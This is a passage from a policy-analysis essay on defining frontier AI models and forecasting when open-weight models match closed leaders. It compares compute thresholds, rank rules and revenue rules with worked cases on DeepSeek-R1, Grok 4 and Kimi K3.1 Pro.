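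A good forecasting question names the model to match, because "the frontier" can move before the deadline, as it did with Palihapitiya's forecast. It should also specify the effort setting and, where possible, use existing scores for that model, because outsiders can't run new tests if the model is withdrawn. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide days after its release because of a US export directive.

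Whether a forecast of parity has come true can depend on the test used. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard", and gives LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. Kimi K3's win over Fable 5 in front-end coding might fulfil that prediction, if a ranking for one kind of programming counts as a major leaderboard. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the top of the Intelligence Index but was 13th on Agent Arena, which uses signals from real users' sessions, such as complaints and failed commands, to estimate how well models perform.

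The version of the test matters as much. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models six points behind GPT-5.5. By late October, the best one was three points behind the leader on the old version of the Intelligence Index and 12 behind on the new one. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* mentioned the rebuilt index and also reported that the gap had narrowed again. If a forecast question had said only "on the Intelligence Index", without specifying a version, its answer could have been disputed.

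An index also hides large weaknesses by averaging results. Nathan Lambert warned in Interconnects that an average can hide one result dramatically different from the rest, and he was ready to bet that the Intelligence Index of the time was somewhat unrepresentative of the true frontier. Someone who cares about a particular skill should ask about a test of that skill, or require the follower to match the target on, say, four tests out of five.

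The question should say who runs the test and which models take part. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, neither of which had a model to sell, jointly assessed Kimi K3 and published its results on a named benchmark beside those of other models. The number of attempts also matters. In A Security's test of hacking skill, which left out Anthropic's models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found more flaws per run than GLM-5.3, but only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once in three runs, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The question also needs a rule for near misses, because Cloutier and colleagues counted DeepSeek-V3 as a match for GPT-4o even though it scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

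Whether and when a forecast of parity came true can depend on whether the model's weights must be public. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing the weights. The licence lets people use and modify the model, but companies that offer it as a service and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A strict definition of "open" might therefore exclude the model.

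Developers may also hold a capability back. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model, and that a draft Chinese rule could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models. A question about whether Chinese open-weight models will match Mythos at hacking could therefore resolve as "no" even if a Chinese developer had built a model that capable.

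A question about the length of a lag needs an explicit starting date. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post about Kimi K2.6, put the gap at under two months counting from the public release of Claude Opus 4.6, but at about six months after allowing for Mythos, which Anthropic was already using internally in February.

A question that meets these conditions might read: "On 30 June 2027, will a model with downloadable weights have a score at least as high as Claude Fable 5.2's on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, with both models at their highest effort settings?" Both scores should be read on the same day, since Artificial Analysis can revise old ones. Weights under a licence like Kimi's would count. The question would be void if Artificial Analysis had stopped publishing that version by then.

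Past cases give a starting probability. The relevant lags are the forward ones, from a leader's release to the first open-weight match:

| Closed model | Time until an open-weight model matched it |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | At most 4.9 months |
| GPT-5 | 8.4 months |
| o3 | 9.4 months |

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, 7.7 months before the deadline. Three of the five matches took less time than that, which suggests a starting estimate of about 60%. The sample is small and mixes several tests, and one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, accounts for two of the three quick matches. Believing followers have become faster since GPT-5 would raise the estimate, while expecting China to restrict exports of its best models would lower it.

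## Which models each definition picks out, and when parity stops counting

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its capability scores, so anyone can test the definitions on real models. The table applies the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a rank rule and a size rule. Under the rank rule, a model is frontier if it put its developer among the three highest-scoring developers on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on its release day. Under the size rule, a model is frontier if its developer's revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded California's threshold of $500 million. The table leaves out the laws' other conditions, such as their start dates.

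| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 10²⁵ line | 10²⁶ line | Rank rule | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | In | Out | In | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 | In | Out | In | In |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 140 | Out | Out | In | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | In | In | In | Probably in |
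| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | In | Out | In | In |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | Out | Out | Out | Unknown |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | Out | Out | Out | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No estimate | 166 | Unknown | Unknown | In | In |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Perhaps 1–2 × 10²⁵ | No score | Probably in | Out | In, on another index | Unknown |

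The compute figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rough calculation, explained below. The other figures are from Epoch AI. In the last column, GPT-4 doesn't qualify because OpenAI launched ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022 and had little revenue that year. Grok 4 probably qualifies because xAI had bought the social network X by then, and California counts affiliates' revenue.

GPT-4 will always be above the European compute line, even though much better models replaced it long ago. Kimi K2.5 used just over a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and falls below the line, but its ECI score is 22 points higher. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty halfway between the two models, Kimi K2.5 would score 90% and GPT-4 10%. A regulator relying only on the compute line would examine GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, the stronger model.

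Grok 4 is the only model that is certain to meet California's compute threshold. GPT-5 was the best public model when it came out, but Epoch AI estimates that it falls short. That estimate is rough and could easily be wrong about GPT-5, which would meet the threshold if OpenAI had used about one and a half times as much compute as Epoch estimates.

The rank rule handles GPT-5 and R1 better, but it is too sensitive to small score differences. Kimi K2.5 missed third place by 1.7 points, less than the margin of error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) called the leading models "nearly indistinguishable from one another", and when scores are that close, a model's exact rank is partly chance. Counting every model within a set range of the best, such as five points, would be less arbitrary.

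Ranking models by compute can leave out the best one. One Epoch AI page counts a model as frontier if it was in the top five by training compute at release, a stricter cutoff than the top ten used in Epoch's database. By Epoch's figures, GPT-5 ranked fourth, behind Grok 4, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has no compute estimate. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and one other model with unreported compute had used more than GPT-5, then GPT-5 would not have counted as frontier, despite being the world's best model.

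### Why a better threshold doesn't solve the problem

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, accept the argument that compute works as an "initial filter". That argument excuses including GPT-4 but not omitting Kimi K2.5, because a model that the filter misses is never given the tests that would show how capable it is.

In Europe, the Commission can close that gap by designating a model below the threshold. But outsiders could establish how good Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 was only after the company had released its weights openly. A designation at that point could still oblige Moonshot to test the model and report incidents, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

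Regulators can also raise or lower the threshold. If the EU lowered its threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to include Kimi K2.5, it would also include Llama 3.1 70B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was about as capable as GPT-4 by Epoch AI's scores. No compute threshold can include Kimi K2.5 and exclude that Llama model, because the Llama model used more compute. Even within a single company, a model that used less compute can score higher. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is above the current threshold, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a smaller Qwen3 model released two months earlier used a third as much compute and scored about a point higher.

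Kumar and Manning also examine a line that moves with the largest training run to date. A line at a tenth of the largest run, Grok 4's, would be 5 × 10²⁵. This is an improvement, because it excludes GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B and still includes GPT-5. But Kimi K2.5 would then fall short of the line by a factor of almost nine, rather than less than two.

A moving line also lets one developer's very large training run change the status of everyone else's models. Until February 2025 the largest known run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the line would have been at 5 × 10²⁴ and R1 would have just missed it. Then xAI released Grok 3, which took seven times as much compute as Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week later, at 3.3 × 10²⁵, and would have fallen just below the new line of 3.5 × 10²⁵ even though it scored slightly higher than Grok 3. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the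 line for three months at a time, which would at least prevent a change in the middle of a launch.

### Counting the models above each line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported that developers had trained over 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4. The list behind that count includes 33 models from 12 developers, among them the Saudi oil company Aramco but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba. Three of the models generate video. The best language model on the list, OpenAI's o3, was nearly 20 ECI points behind the leader by September 2026, so the list now shows which developers had large computers in 2025 rather than which models are at the frontier.

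The count is also approximate, partly because Epoch AI estimated the training compute of several closed models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, from their benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, a model trained with half the compute of the European threshold can appear to exceed it. Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably below the threshold but might not be.

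Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would pass each fixed line by the end of each year:

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% range) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They began with the total compute available for AI work, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and that the largest model each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training share. They divided the rest as developers had since 2017, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the largest. A program then drew models of different sizes until it had used up the compute, and repeated this 1,000 times.

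For a line set at a tenth of the largest run, the same method predicts a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A short calculation shows why the number hardly changes. Suppose the largest model takes 16% of the year's training compute, roughly the middle of their range, and the average model above the line is 40% of its size. The number of models above the line is then

0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4) ≈ 14

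Total compute cancels out, so the industry's growth rate doesn't affect the count, but the largest run's share of the total does. If more developers could afford runs close to the largest, that share would fall and the count would rise. The steady forecast therefore assumes that the number of developers training near the largest scale stays about the same, which is one of the things people who study the spread of capabilities disagree about.

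A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), came out a month later and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios gave 10 and 80 for 2027.

By mid-2025, 33 models had been identified as above the European line and 22 more were in doubt, so Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 for the end of that year was well within reach. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 put only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4), which matches the bottom of the forecast range. The figure for Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI's later table leaves it out. Six models released in 2025 have estimates above the moving line, one fewer than the bottom of the range for that year, but several Google and OpenAI models have no estimate and could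 make up the difference.

Very large runs may have become rarer because they disappointed people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts reports that bigger pre-training runs were no longer paying off, and the cool reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm them. Developers could get more from reasoning training, and according to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 used about as much compute as GPT-4.5.

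Nobody outside the companies can check either forecast for 2026. Epoch AI's table from May gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A lack of money clearly wouldn't hold down the number of models above 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the rental price used earlier, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, so a twentieth of that quarter's spending would pay for three such runs. The supply of chips has also kept up with the forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Kumar and Manning assumed, as one of their main inputs, that the usable stock would grow 2.25 times. Based on these figures, the number of models above 10²⁶ is probably well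 beyond three by now, but I am inferring this from budgets because I have no count of the models themselves.

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the number of parameters and often the amount of training data, so outsiders can estimate roughly where those models fall relative to a compute threshold. The leading developers publish neither, so unless a regulator can demand the figures, the threshold is easier to check for followers than for the companies it was mainly written for.

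Counts of training runs can also miss a developer catching up. Epoch AI's forecast treats DeepSeek-R1 and V3 as a single model because R1 came from further training of V3. That is sensible for counting large training runs, but it means that R1, the best-known case of catching up in 2025, would not have raised the count.

### Matching the definition to the question

An investor or trade official who wants to know which companies or countries lead needs to know a model's rank or, better, whether it falls within a band near the top. For this purpose, parity with an older model stops counting quickly. Since early 2024, the typical leading model has stayed in first place for about seven weeks, so a developer that takes six months to match it will usually do so after the lead has changed several times. That developer may still deserve credit for speed, but once three or four others have reached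 the same level, reaching it is poor evidence that a developer can lead.

If the concern is danger, the frontier should be defined by a fixed threshold, ideally based on tested capabilities, with compute as an early warning for models nobody has tested yet. Under this definition, matching a capability counts until defences improve enough that the capability can no longer do damage. For example, if software makers have fixed every flaw that a model of a given level can find and exploit, another model at that level matters much less. Until then, some matches matter more than others. A second closed model at a dangerous level adds a second company whose weights might be stolen or whose safeguards might fail. The first open-weight model at that level makes the capability available to anyone, so a tenth changes little.

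Kumar and Manning leave open whether a fixed or a moving threshold is better, because the answer depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. A fixed threshold seems better for known dangers such as hacking, and a moving one for unknown dangers, since the strongest models are the most likely to do something nobody has seen before.

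A size rule picks out companies that can pay for audits, incident reporting and round-the-clock security, as a firm with $500 million in revenue can. Parity doesn't affect which companies qualify, because matching a benchmark score doesn't make a company bigger. Size is a bad way to decide which models to test, though. In March 2023 OpenAI had the most capable model in the world, but it would have been too small to owe the fuller duties under California's measure. A size rule works better as a second step, to decide how much to require of a developer whose model another rule has already picked out.

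### DeepSeek-R1

The January 2025 version of R1 was a frontier achievement by rank, because its ECI score put DeepSeek behind only OpenAI. R1 scored about three points below the full version of OpenAI's o1 and more than five points above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's best Gemini. It came out 46 days after the full o1 launched and 34 days after o1 reached OpenAI's API. Epoch AI (2026) used R1 as its example of an "incredible diffusion of capabilities" in 2025. R1 was also the first downloadable model to come so close to the leader in reasoning, and DeepSeek explained how it had trained the model.

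R1 was not a frontier model under either compute threshold, since training it took less than half the operations needed to reach the lower one. This is a serious weakness in using those thresholds to watch for followers.

The improved version of R1, from May 2025, nearly matched o1, but by then o1's level was only a baseline. OpenAI had released o3, which scored five points higher, six weeks earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached almost the same score as the new R1 in February. The new R1 was better than the original but ranked lower, because DeepSeek's rivals had improved more than it had in the four months between the two versions.

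### Grok 4

Grok 4 is the only model in the table that probably passes all four tests, though its capability did not stand out. Its ECI score of 147.4 was almost the same as that of o3, which was 12 weeks older, and less than a point above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 overtook it 29 days later. Grok 4 was about as capable as a model had to be for its developer to compete with OpenAI and Google.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, xAI carried out the largest training run known at the time about two years after it was founded, and joined the top three developers as a result. That shows an industrial ability to buy, power and operate chips on a scale that few others could manage. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's model with about 1/86 of the compute. xAI's industrial ability still matters for predicting who might lead later, if the company learns to use its chips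 more efficiently.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its developer has released enough information to attempt one with the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per training token. For Kimi K2, an earlier model in the series, the rule gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. This calculation uses the 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens reported in The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*.

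K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, according to Metro Libre. If it was trained on as much text as K2, it would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European line. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion tokens, which would bring K3.1 Pro to 1.9 × 10²⁵. Post-training would add to both figures, and the Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* quotes Moonshot's description of the model as an upgraded Kimi K3 with significantly more post-training compute. So K3.1 Pro is probably above the European line, and may have taken about as much compute as GPT-4. To reach California's line, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe.

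More efficient training makes the raw total even less informative. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that K3's design and training methods turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. If that is true, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 2026 achieved as much as a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations using the company's methods from a year earlier, but the legal threshold does not adjust for this.

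K3.1 Pro counted as a frontier model by rank for a few days. When Moonshot put it on sale on 23 October 2026, it ranked second on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, a new version of the index with harder tests put it 12 points behind. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the top score further in November. K3.1 Pro was still the best downloadable model in early December, so it remained the frontier for anyone who needed to run a model on their own machines.

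Moonshot's model matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the old index unusually fast, in 64 days by Raschka's count. But Moonshot was the fourth developer to reach that level, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the match was closer to a baseline that every company hoping to lead had already met.

If a regulator had drawn the fixed line for danger at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too risky for general release in April, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro would probably be over it, and no later release from Anthropic or OpenAI would change that. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored well above the level that the US government's testers had measured for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. It did so even though Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company didn't want to push an open-weight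 model to the "absolute limits" of offensive cyber capability.

Moonshot's revenue is making it easier to judge whether the company can bear a large developer's duties. Mint, citing Bloomberg, says Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in August 2026 and that the company is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. If it rises steadily between those figures, Moonshot would take in about $500 million in the last four months of the year alone. California's size test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so Moonshot could pass it in 2027. It would still have no duties under California's SB 53 until it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and K3.1 Pro came close to the leading models with perhaps a fifth of that.
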